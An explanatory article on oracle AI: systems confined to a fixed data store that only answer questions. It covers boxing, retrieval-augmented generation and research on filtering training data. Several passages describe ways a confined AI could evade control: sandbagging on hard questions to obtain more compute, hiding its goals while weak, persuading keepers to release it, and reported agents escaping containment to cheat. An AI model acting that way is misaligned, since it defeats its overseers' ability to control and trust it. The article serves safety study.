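# Oracle AI: systems confined to a fixed data store that only answer questions

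## What is an oracle AI, and what does a fixed data store add?

An oracle AI, or *oracle*, is an artificial intelligence system whose only intended effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. It doesn't send e-mail, place orders or move machinery; people read its answers and decide what to do about them. The definition includes the word "intended" because every running computer has other effects: it draws power, warms the room and gives off radio noise. In the strictest version of the proposal, the oracle also works from a fixed, local data store and has no connection to anything else.

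People usually contrast an oracle with an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The contrast is rough, since a system could pursue outcomes in the world using only its answers.

The name "oracle" is usually credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though the evidence is thin. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, credits him without giving a source, and Pablo's short Effective Altruism Forum entry, also titled *Oracle AI*, says only that the name is "apparently" his. The main academic treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), reviews ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), grants that oracles "appear more benign"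 than systems that carry out wishes or follow their own goals, then asks how far that appearance can be trusted. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider public. Interest in designs without agency has revived since 2025, most visibly with Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

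Bostrom's book sorts possible superintelligent systems, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, into four types. To see how they differ, suppose a town's water company loses a fifth of its water through leaking pipes and asks an AI for help.

An *oracle* answers questions. Asked which stretches of pipe are most likely to be leaking, it gives a water company's engineers a list with a probability for each, and they decide where to dig. A *genie* carries out commands. Told to halve the leakage, it lowers the pressure, shuts valves and hires contractors, then waits for the next command. A *sovereign* pursues an open-ended goal, such as keeping a town supplied with clean water, for years and on its own judgement. It would deal with leaks without being told to whenever they interfered with that goal. A *tool* is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals,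 such as a simulator of the pipe network that an engineer uses to compare the flow at different pressures.

*Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarizes Bostrom's view that each of these types can more or less imitate the others. A genie behaves as an oracle if its owners only ever command it to answer questions. An oracle can do a genie's work by printing step-by-step instructions for halving the leakage, though only as fast as staff can follow them, and on request it could print the source code for a genie. A sovereign is hard to tell from a genie if its standing goal is to do whatever its owners would have commanded.

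On this view, the types differ in how people can keep control of them. An oracle needs only a narrow output channel, so its builders can seal off everything else, a method known as *boxing*. A genie has to be able to act. Bostrom sees little advantage in confining a genie to a sealed workshop, because an oracle could supply a blueprint for the same object, which people could inspect before building anything. He also doubts that a command to stop is a reliable safeguard. It works on a genie with a harmless fault, but if carrying out the earlier command has become the genie's final goal, it will disregard the new one. A sovereign could not do its job if it were boxed.

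Grace tried to place the types on two scales, how far a system acts on preferences and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Oracles had no single position on her chart, since some belong with the tools and others are closer to tightly constrained genies. A reader replying to her notes suggested everyday examples of each type, such as pocket calculators and search engines for oracles, industrial robots and satellite navigation for genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars for sovereigns. Most of these fit, but satellite navigation is not obviously a genie. The driver still steers, and a device that only recommends a route is an oracle or a tool.

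Quillette (2024) applied the same labels to commercial products, classing ChatGPT, as OpenAI launched it in November 2022, as an oracle, and the customised versions that users could link to actions a year later as genies. These labels describe the interfaces fairly but leave out most of what the oracle proposal is about. Bostrom reserved the bare word "oracle" for a system with superhuman ability across all subjects, and ChatGPT had neither that ability nor the confinement described in the 2012 paper. The genie label fits current systems better. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) apply it to AI agents, one of which got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. An oracle could at most have described this method, leaving a person to decide whether to use it.

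Oracles also differ in the questions they take. One that accepts only yes-or-no questions can reply with a single bit, plus a few more to express confidence. Open questions are harder to specify because they have many truthful answers, most of them useless ("some of the pipes are underground"), so the designer needs a measure of how informative or appropriate an answer is. A narrow oracle might take only mathematical questions in a formal language. LessWrong also reports a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser based on what the system computes. An *advisor* answers questions about what people ought to do, a *question-answerer* answers questions about how things are, and a *predictor* takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data. For the water company, these would be "what should we do about the leaks?", "which pipes are leaking?" and a forecast of next month's meter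 readings. The advisor is by far the most demanding, since good advice about leaks depends on what the town cares about, such as its water bills, its roads and the river it draws from. According to the entry, specifying an advisor is as hard as specifying an AI that shares human values, and anyone who could do that wouldn't need an oracle.

### One question from start to finish

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the oracle runs on one bounded piece of hardware, that its operators can shut it down and reset it, and that its background knowledge sits in a separate module it can read but not alter.

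Each assumption makes a later precaution possible. If the machine is in one place, somebody can build a wall around it and count the cables that go through, which nobody can do for a program spread over several data centres. Resetting returns the machine to a known state, so nothing it worked out during one question carries over to the next. Storing the knowledge in a separate module makes resetting practical, because wiping the working memory would otherwise destroy the knowledge too. Keeping that module read-only stops the system from leaving itself notes that would survive the reset.

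To put the water company's question to this kind of oracle, the engineers first assemble the *corpus*, the fixed, read-only body of data that the oracle may consult. It might hold pipe maps, thirty years of repair records, soil surveys and hydraulics textbooks. They carry it to the machine on a disk and lock it against writing. An operator then enters the question. Bostrom suggests loading the question into memory before the program starts and allowing only a fixed number of computational steps, after which the machine has to stop. The program searches the records, considers the age of each pipe and the soil around it, and lists ten stretches of pipe.

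The oracle sends the list through the *answer channel*, the only authorised path for information to leave the system, which could be a screen or a printer. The engineers read the list, compare it with what they know of the streets, and decide whether to dig. If the builders are still training the system, they score the answer, perhaps against what the engineers found when they dug. The operator then wipes the working memory and restarts the program from its stored copy. An *episode* consists of one question, its answer, any scoring, and the reset.

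Bostrom would end the run after a single answer because a system whose goal was accuracy over all the questions it ever receives could improve its record by steering people towards easy questions. If its goal covers only the one question already loaded, it has no later questions to make easier.

An oracle confined to a fixed data store still exchanges information with the world in several ways. The corpus is loaded once, before the start, but every question can add information. A question about leaks in the northern district reveals that somebody suspects that district, which may appear nowhere in the records. A score is also an input, because it reflects what happened in the world. Information leaves through the answers and through any *covert channel*, an unintended path out of a confined system. Answers can also affect later inputs. If engineers dig where the oracle pointed and a colleague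 adds their repair records to next year's corpus, the new corpus contains traces of the old answers. The general point, made on LessWrong, is that a system with an input and an output is not causally isolated from the world, whatever confines it.

### Reading, answering and aiming

Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers often assume an oracle is boxed and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. This conflates restrictions that a builder can impose separately on what the system can read, what it can output, and what it aims at.

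Ordinary machines already have some of these features without the others. A chatbot that searches the live web and replies only in text has almost no limit on what it reads but a firm limit on its output. A chemical plant controller that is cut off from every network and runs from a fixed manual reads very little but opens real valves. Limits on what a system reads or outputs don't determine its aim. Two oracles could have the same corpus, hardware and printer, with one trained to give answers that prove correct and the other trained to give answers that customers rate highly. An inspector who examined only their confinement would find no difference, but they might print quite different answers to an awkward question.

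Bostrom distinguishes *capability control*, which limits what a system can do, from *motivation selection*, which shapes what it would try to do. A fixed data store can be either. In the 2012 architecture it is capability control, because the data are in the module and no cable leads anywhere else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats it as motivation selection by making a preloaded corpus, such as a stored snapshot of the internet, part of the system's goal, which is to answer using only the resources its designers have designated.

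The two versions fail in different ways, and the one that relies on hardware is much easier to check because anyone can look for a cable. A goal that refers to "designated resources" works only if the system keeps understanding that phrase as its designers did, and Bostrom doubts that it would after a large enough advance in its understanding of the world. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, and instructions written in terms of phlogiston would have had no clear meaning afterwards. Designers who define permitted resources in today's concepts run the same risk if the machine revises those concepts.

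A fixed data store by itself restricts only what the oracle can read. It does not limit how long or persuasive an answer can be, and it does not give the system an aim. It lets the operators list and inspect every document the oracle may consult, and run the same question against the same data twice, which no one can do with a system that reads the live internet. However, the data goes out of date. The water company's oracle cannot account for a main that burst this morning unless someone mentions it in the question.

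### A fixed store is not fixed knowledge

Something close to an oracle AI with a fixed data store is now easy to build. A company can install a language model on its own server, disconnect the server from the network and have the model answer from a folder of documents. The common method is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the model answers using passages fetched from a document store.

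It works in a few steps. A program cuts the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

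Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's vector. The closer the value is to 1, the more similar the two vectors are in direction. The program adds the few passages with the highest values to the model's input, along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer.

The likeness to the 2012 design is strong. The library is separate from the machine that reads it, the operators can make it read-only, and the model carries nothing from one question to the next unless the surrounding software stores it. The difference lies in the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training has set. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the weights retain a good deal of what was there. Write D for the document store, R(q, D) for the passages fetched for question q, T for the training data and θ for the weights. The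 answer a is then a draw from

p_θ(a | q, R(q, D)), where θ = Train(T).

The store appears only in R. The training data affect every word of the answer through θ, and emptying the folder does not change that. A model whose store contains only pipe maps can still name the capital of France, and it can discuss human psychology or computer security if its training text covered them. Operators often add an instruction to answer only from the supplied passages. That instruction is more input text, which the model tends to follow because of its training. It is therefore a weak restriction on what the model aims to do, whereas the 2012 paper assumed a physical restriction on what the system could read.

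The system's knowledge can also change while the data store stays the same. If the company replaces its language model with a newer one, the system gains whatever the newer training data contained. Freezing the weights as well stops this growth, but it doesn't show what the weights already hold. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom could assume a machine that reasons in one part and keeps its background knowledge in another. A language model uses the same weights for both, so no one can remove the background knowledge and keep the reasoning. A builder who wants the oracle to know only what is in the corpus has to choose the training data as strictly as the documents, but thirty years of repair records are far too little text to teach a model to understand the question.

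## Why restrict a capable AI to answering questions?

Restricting an AI to answering questions makes it much less useful. It can't close a valve when a water main bursts, and its advice has no effect until somebody reads it. People who favour the restriction accept this loss because they think most of the danger in a capable AI comes from agency, and much less from intelligence alone.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make the current case for this view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Developers who train a system to pursue a goal cannot list everything they would find unacceptable, so the goal they write down has gaps. Even if it had none, training may instil a different goal that produced the same behaviour in every test. Whatever its goal, the system will usually achieve more by staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings. While it is weaker than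 its operators, it would be rational for the system to hide that it is pursuing these aims. Each of these steps requires a system that selects actions for their results, but not malice. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a way to avoid building such a system.

In their account, a system's degree of agency depends on how intelligent it is, how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and its *affordances*, the range of actions open to it. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but paralysed, who has no affordances however intelligent he is. In fact many such patients can still blink, and one dictated a book that way, so they resemble an oracle more closely than the example was meant to show. On this view, developers can make an AI less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, reducing its possible actions or shortening the period over which it can plan, and an oracle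 can combine all three restrictions.

In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, applied similar reasoning to that year's incidents, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks. His explanation, which he offers as a set of hypotheses, suggests that restricting a system to answering questions may not remove every cause of misbehaviour. Of the three kinds of trial-and-error training he describes, only one teaches a model to act in the outside world. The other two reward correct answers to checkable problems and replies that human raters like, and developers can use both on systems that only talk. Flattery, his first example of misbehaviour, occurs in ordinary chat.

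### Fewer actions, with a person in between

The simplest argument for restricting an AI to answering questions is that it limits what the AI can do. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong grants that a superintelligent machine might talk its way out of a box, but he still defends using one. An AI with access to a factory would have countless physical ways to escape, while a well-designed box would leave it only persuasion. He also prefers crude barriers to sophisticated ones, because a capable machine might hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

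An oracle has far fewer ways to affect the world than an agent on the internet. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so an AI with only a network connection might have as much reach as a chief executive. But they also count conversation with the operators as an affordance, or a means of acting on the world, so even a sealed oracle has at least one.

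The person who reads the answer is a further safeguard, but how much they help depends heavily on the question. If the water company's oracle names a stretch of pipe, the engineers can listen for the leak before they dig up the road, and a wrong answer wastes an afternoon of their time. If it recommends a fifty-year plan for the region's reservoirs, they may be unable to spot a flaw in it.

In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace considers this difficulty for a genie that describes its plan before carrying it out. A plan for a large piece of the future has far more details than a short conversation can hold, so the machine has to choose which ones to mention. It will mention the disastrous one only if it already suspects its owner might object. Review therefore helps when the machine is unsure about its owner's values, but does little when it is wrong about them and has no sign of its mistake. Grace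 adds that review takes people's time and slows everything down, perhaps enough for supervised systems to lose out to unsupervised ones.

### Accuracy against values

People disagree far more about what is good than about what would count as a correct answer. Armstrong therefore argues that differences in values, even those between Hitler and Gandhi, are irrelevant to a safe oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI their own values, and would consider the others' machines dangerous. If they set out to build a safe oracle instead, they would all want a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately.

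To suggest how much work this saves, he uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Writing K for that length, his claim comes to roughly

K(safe agent) ≈ K(safe oracle) + K(values).

Armstrong concludes that a safe agent is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle because the values of all these groups take so long to describe. He doesn't ask readers to take this too literally, and they shouldn't, because no program can compute K in general and the length of a description is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a machine to learn the thing described. A full description of English would be enormous, yet language models learned it from examples.

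A rule that keeps the oracle in its box is also harder to write than it looks, because it has to define "the oracle". Armstrong's attempted definition covers the physical machine, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave similarly, and any set of smaller programs that together would do the same. Accuracy alone is no better as a goal. Bostrom describes a machine told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, that converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines a universe filled with tiny users asking tiny questions, because these are the quickest to answer. Bostrom's remedy is to combine accuracy with a goal of affecting the world as little as possible, except through accurate and non-manipulative answers. The designer must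 then define "effect" and "manipulative", and a poor definition would lead to poor trade-offs. Bostrom still expects this to be easier than writing down a complete set of values, since it covers how the machine should behave in one situation rather than in all of them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also concede in *Thinking inside the box* that a machine must already grasp human concepts to pick an informative and understandable answer from the many accurate ones. Suppose the engineers ask why the pressure fell on Tuesday. The answer "Because water left the pipes faster than it entered" is accurate but unhelpful. To reply that a contractor left a hydrant open, the machine needs some idea of what the engineers already know and what they could do something about.

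Understanding human concepts is still a weaker requirement than sharing human values, since a con artist can understand his victims without sharing their values. Armstrong's comparison therefore holds for questions with a definite answer that rival groups could check, such as where the leak is, but fails when the machine must choose which of many true things to mention and the choice has large effects. An oracle making such choices is "moonlighting as a sovereign", according to one contributor to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading-group thread on Bostrom's chapter.

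### Short runs and narrow subjects

An oracle can stop and be reset after each question, whereas an agent that runs a water network for a year can spend that year on a plan. Suppose a machine would benefit from a second network cable. If it ran continuously, it could earn the engineers' trust over several months, mention the cable in passing and wait. A reset would erase its record of what it had told whom, so Armstrong credits resetting with preventing certain kinds of long-term plan.

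Resetting the AI does not prevent other kinds of strategy. A blueprint that takes ten minutes to print can have effects for decades, so a single short episode may contain a whole plan. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* describes an AI that answers easy questions correctly and fakes failure on hard ones, claiming to lack resources, until its operators give it more computing power than it needs. This strategy does not require memory, because the same program could make the same choice each time it is restarted. Another participant proposes demanding a record of randomly chosen parts of each computation to expose faked failures, but accepts that nobody knows how well this would work as tasks become more complex.

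Operators can also undo the benefit of short runs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user can turn their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to reach a goal, doing it and reporting what happened. For example, an engineer might turn the valve named in each answer, type in the new pressure and ask again. The engineer is then acting for the system and carrying information from one run to the next, so the project can continue indefinitely even though each run is short.

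Limiting what an oracle knows offers a different kind of protection, because a machine with no concept of people can't work out how to persuade them. Bostrom imagines an oracle restricted to formal mathematics that could instantly solve problems that would take the whole profession a century. It could do this without knowing that mathematicians exist. An oracle on metal fatigue or pipe flow might not need to know about people either.

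This protection depends on showing that the machine's knowledge is narrow, and restricting the questions it accepts doesn't show that. A language model that accepts only formal notation still has whatever information about people its weights contain. Narrowness also doesn't prevent misuse. A toxicology oracle could contain nothing about human society and still give a poisoner the information he wants.

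An oracle cannot be kept narrow in some subjects, because it has to know about people. Steel corrodes at the same rate whatever anyone believes, so an engineering oracle can leave beliefs out. But the price of steel depends on strikes, elections, wars and what buyers expect other buyers to do, so an economics oracle that left people out would forecast badly. Politics is mostly about what people want and what changes their minds. Good forecasts in either field require the same knowledge that a manipulator would use, and a designer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the forecasts.

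A technical service can also become a social one while still accepting the same question. Another contributor to the reading-group thread imagines a future version of Google Maps that uses data on each driver's habits to reduce congestion by spreading drivers across different roads. Each driver still just asks for a route, but the software now manages traffic across a city. If its designers forget to count failure to arrive as an error, it may learn to favour roads with more accidents.

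### Using an oracle to make other AI safe

Bostrom also sees an oracle as a possible first step towards safer systems of other kinds. Its builders could show it an AI design that somebody claims is safe and ask it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or fewer. They wouldn't have to trust the oracle completely, because a flaw can be easy to confirm once the oracle has pointed it out. Bostrom advises asking few such questions, since each reply gives an untrustworthy oracle a chance to influence the reader.

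However, experts can check the oracle's answer about a design only when it names a flaw. If it reports no flaw, how much they learn depends on how much they already trusted it, and an oracle with its own aims might approve exactly the designs that serve those aims. Its help is therefore most reliable for rejecting bad designs, but the people building an AI eventually need grounds for accepting a design.

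Bengio and colleagues likewise want their Scientist AI to assist research on safer superintelligent systems, and they give it a second job as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by some agent will cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if

P(harm | a, c) < ε,

where a is the proposed action, c the circumstances and ε the level of risk that people have decided to tolerate. This is a good use for an accurate predictor. It also gives away one of the oracle's advantages, because a guardrail that checks thousands of actions an hour can't have a person reading every answer. Its estimates decide directly which actions happen, and an error goes straight through to the valve.

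### If a safe oracle is possible, why not a safe agent?

Critics argue that anyone able to build a safe oracle could probably also build a safe agent, so the restriction would serve little purpose. In one version of this argument, Bostrom thinks that answering any question in ordinary language is as hard as building general AI, and that whoever managed it could probably also build an AI with a decent understanding of what people intend. That is plausible, but an AI could understand people's intentions without acting on them, so the critics would still have to explain how the agent comes to have good goals.

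Supporters of oracles often assume that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals, so nobody has to give it the right ones. Yudkowsky, whom *Superintelligence 15* quotes at length, replies that such a machine needs goals to decide how to think. To give superintelligent answers, it has to plan what to learn and pick one reply out of a vast number of possible ones. He suggests that people miss this because they don't notice their own goals in such cases. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that he wanted anything, although he wanted to answer, owned a watch and knew where to look.

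If Yudkowsky is right, an oracle's builders face some of the same problem as an agent's builders, but they may not face all of it and may still have reason to keep the restriction. Armstrong accepts that a complete solution to the problem of motivation would let people build any kind of AI safely. He defends confinement for the case in which they have only a partial solution. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* similarly complains that critics treat safety as all or nothing, when engineers normally combine imperfect safeguards.

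Simple arithmetic shows when this reply works. Let p be the probability that a system has dangerous goals, and suppose that an unrestricted system with such goals always causes a disaster. Let q be the probability that it still causes one when it can only answer questions. The restriction lowers the risk from p to pq. With invented values of p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10. But if the builders feel protected and take less care over the goals, p may rise. If it rises to 0.5, the risk becomes 25 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk with more care and no restriction. A more capable system would probably also have a higher q, since it would be better at getting round the restriction. These uncertainties are consistent with the 2012 paper's conclusion that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

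The operator's goals matter as well as the machine's. Bostrom warns that a superintelligent oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and partly for this reason he doesn't regard oracles as obviously safer than genies or sovereigns. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer and reader of *Superintelligence 15*, thought the prospect of a dictator with an oracle was a reason to want a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command. Bostrom considers a milder version, an oracle that declines to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. Such an oracle would have to predict what its answers will cause people to do, and that ability is much of what it would need to cause a catastrophe itself.

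## What does a fixed corpus keep from the system?

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the most thorough plan for keeping an AI ignorant of people, so that it cannot work out how to influence them. In his "leakproof singularity", AI would be created inside a simulated world with its own physical laws and no information from ours, while people watched from outside to see whether the inhabitants were safe to deal with. A blog report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules, including no external input, no "red pills" (actions that would let an inhabitant out, as in the film *The Matrix*) and slow progress. The inhabitants also must not discover how the observers react, since a very intelligent system could learn from those reactions what would persuade someone to release it.

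Chalmers conceded in 2010 that a perfectly leakproof simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. People can learn from the simulation only by observing it, and what they observe can influence them. They also design the simulation, so its quirks may hold clues about them. He still recommended the method for early systems, which would be less able to exploit such clues, because it would give people some time to study those systems.

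The proposal assumes that builders could grow an intelligent system inside a world with no human text. Language models get most of their ability from human-written text, so training one breaks the rule against external input, and each question breaks it again. Before a system that had never heard of cities or pipes could try to tell a water company where to dig, engineers would have to explain a good deal about both. An oracle for formal mathematics might come close to Chalmers's ideal. But any oracle that answers questions about our world needs data about it, and its keepers then have to worry about what else it could infer from that data.

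### How much can a system infer from a little data?

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts people in the position of the confined AI. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. They stop after about six weeks and 4,194,304 signals. People as able as Einstein are common in the story's world, and they find that the signals form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. In the ten years before a second grid arrives, they work out that the first could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The next two grids let them infer how these objects move. Much later they realise that the senders are rather stupid and that their own universe is probably a simulation on the senders' computer. They study the senders' psychology, talk them into granting an internet connection and start building machines in the senders' world. This takes three days for the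 senders and half a billion years for the people.

In the story, Yudkowsky argues against the belief that a system must stay ignorant if its keepers give it little data. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer. One more bit (a yes or no) cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability remaining on the competing hypotheses, so a reasoner that starts with 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses would need at least n bits to find the right one. A page of text takes about 20,000 bits, so a message of four million bits has, in principle, far more than enough to pick out one theory from all those that would fit on a page. A repetitive message carries only as much information as its compressed version, but the limit is still far above anything people achieve.

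His boldest claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He does not claim that it would believe the theory, and the frames could give it no reason to. Near the ground, Einstein's and Newton's predictions for the apple's fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. The machine would have to think of general relativity by working through the simple laws a universe might have, with very little help from the apple.

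The argument therefore depends on simple laws and almost unlimited time to think. It works much better for physics than for most of the facts an oracle could use against its keepers. Nobody can derive an operator's name or a building's layout from the law of gravity, and Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Real records are full of correlations. In a water company's repair records, jobs cluster on weekdays and almost stop in late December, costs rise steadily over thirty years, and crews reach some districts within hours and others after several days. The engineers who loaded these records thought they were supplying data about pipes, but a careful reader who had never heard of human society could infer a working week, a holiday and inflation, and might suspect that some people's complaints count for more than others'.

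### Facts that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can make inferences of this kind. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that is, they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of data. The data gave distances and directions between well-known cities and five hidden cities, known only by labels such as "City 50337". One statement put Sydney 16,900 kilometres from City 50337. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements revealed this. The researchers used only well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not guess from a near neighbour. They also added noise to the distances. Each hidden city had about 5,000 statements, and the researchers repeated the training ten times with different labels.

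They then asked questions unlike any in the training data. When asked directly which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. The models could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When choosing a food eaten in the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent.

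The geometry is easy. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third picks one of them. But the models were trained on the statements separately, and they answered without writing out any working. A keeper who read every document and every answer would not have seen the models make the inference.

In another task, the models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell which of these two coins a GPT-3.5 model had been trained on from the probabilities it gave. Models trained on pairs of numbers could often write down the simple function connecting them, but they did badly, though better than the baseline, when the data came from an unlabelled mixture of two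 functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge, which would need far more complex inferences.

The city experiment was also easier than recovering a fact that builders had removed completely, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris from its original training and the researchers hid only the connection between Paris and a label. On the other hand, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, and both models are now old. The 56 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a capable oracle could do. GPT-3.5 did worse when it read up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training on them. That result shouldn't give builders much comfort, because the researchers did not let the model reason step by step in that test, which many current models do routinely.

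### Removing a subject from the training data

Builders can remove far more than a single fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords. The stronger filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. For the last stage of training, a weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a second model, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than one per cent of the computation used for training.

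To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a second test that never showed the model the options side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

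A low score does not prove that a model lacks knowledge, because the model can have knowledge in its weights that it doesn't use in its answers. Fine-tuning helps to tell the two cases apart. Hidden knowledge tends to come back after a little further training on the subject, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the new text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text, and the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps. Their resistance was more than ten times greater than that of models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid the suppression, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

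The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, since the benchmark and its documents cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering whole documents can miss knowledge that appears in scraps. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained on English pages in 2019, picked up some basic French from the phrases that those pages occasionally quoted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, mention this case as a reason to remove individual tokens instead of documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

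slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, L is that model's error in predicting medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation that training on unfiltered text would need to reach the same error. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. The token-filtered model was therefore about as good in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They still learned to refuse medical questions, and did so better than the unfiltered model. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because a capable oracle would probably be much larger than any model in these experiments.

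Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report a less reassuring result. They also removed medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training tokens, and then measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion weights needed only 0.10 million, or roughly five for every million tokens in its original training. It needed 2.09 million when they also interrupted the training every fifty steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

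These figures need not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured how well they predicted medical prose, and a model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Their unfiltered model was also easy to match, because it had trained on educational web pages rather than a collection of medical papers. Still, the difference between 0.10 million tokens and 305 million shows that certifying an oracle as ignorant of a subject can depend heavily on the test.

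### Putting the missing text back

An oracle's operators can restore a missing subject without fine-tuning by adding a document to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstracts, which showed that they could still understand text about the facts that filtering had removed. *Circuit-breaking*, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, prevented models from using the abstracts because it disrupts their internal processing of a chosen subject. But circuit-breaking and every other defence the researchers tried failed when they combined supplied text with fine-tuning.

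This is a weakness for a developer who publishes a model's weights, since anyone can supply the missing text, but it could be an advantage for someone building an oracle. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive documents in a database and let the model consult them only when working for trusted users. For a narrow subject, filtering comes close to the separation of reasoning from background knowledge that the 2012 design assumed.

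Filtering also makes it easier to tell whether a model follows an instruction to answer only from the documents. With an ordinary model, a correct answer looks the same whether it came from the supplied passage or from the weights. If a textbook in the store gives the melting point of lead as 327 degrees, an engineer can change it to 372 in a test copy and ask again. A model that still answers 327 is not relying on the passage. Operators can also measure how often a model goes beyond its documents by asking questions that the store cannot answer and calculating the share it answers anyway.

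This rate depends on the questions. A model is unlikely to have learned the number of a valve in a side street, but it was probably trained on a lot of text about how cast iron corrodes, so it is more likely to add something about corrosion. The evidence is stronger with a filtered model. If it fails a question without the passage and answers correctly with it, the correct answer almost certainly depended on the passage.

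A model that takes every fact from the documents still uses its weights to choose how to present those facts. If engineers ask about ten leaking pipes, it might list them in order of risk or cost, and describe the first as "urgent" or as "worth a look". The corpus does not determine these choices, and they may affect what the engineers do more than the facts do.

### Questions about people

Medicine and weapons biology suit filtering because their facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge of this kind but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.

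Knowledge of how to influence people seems to fall between the two. A builder could remove every textbook on sales technique, but people also try to persuade each other in novels, court judgments and letters of complaint, and almost anything written for readers shows what its author expected would influence them. Such text might even teach a model some human goals. Removing all of it would leave the model too little text to learn the language from.

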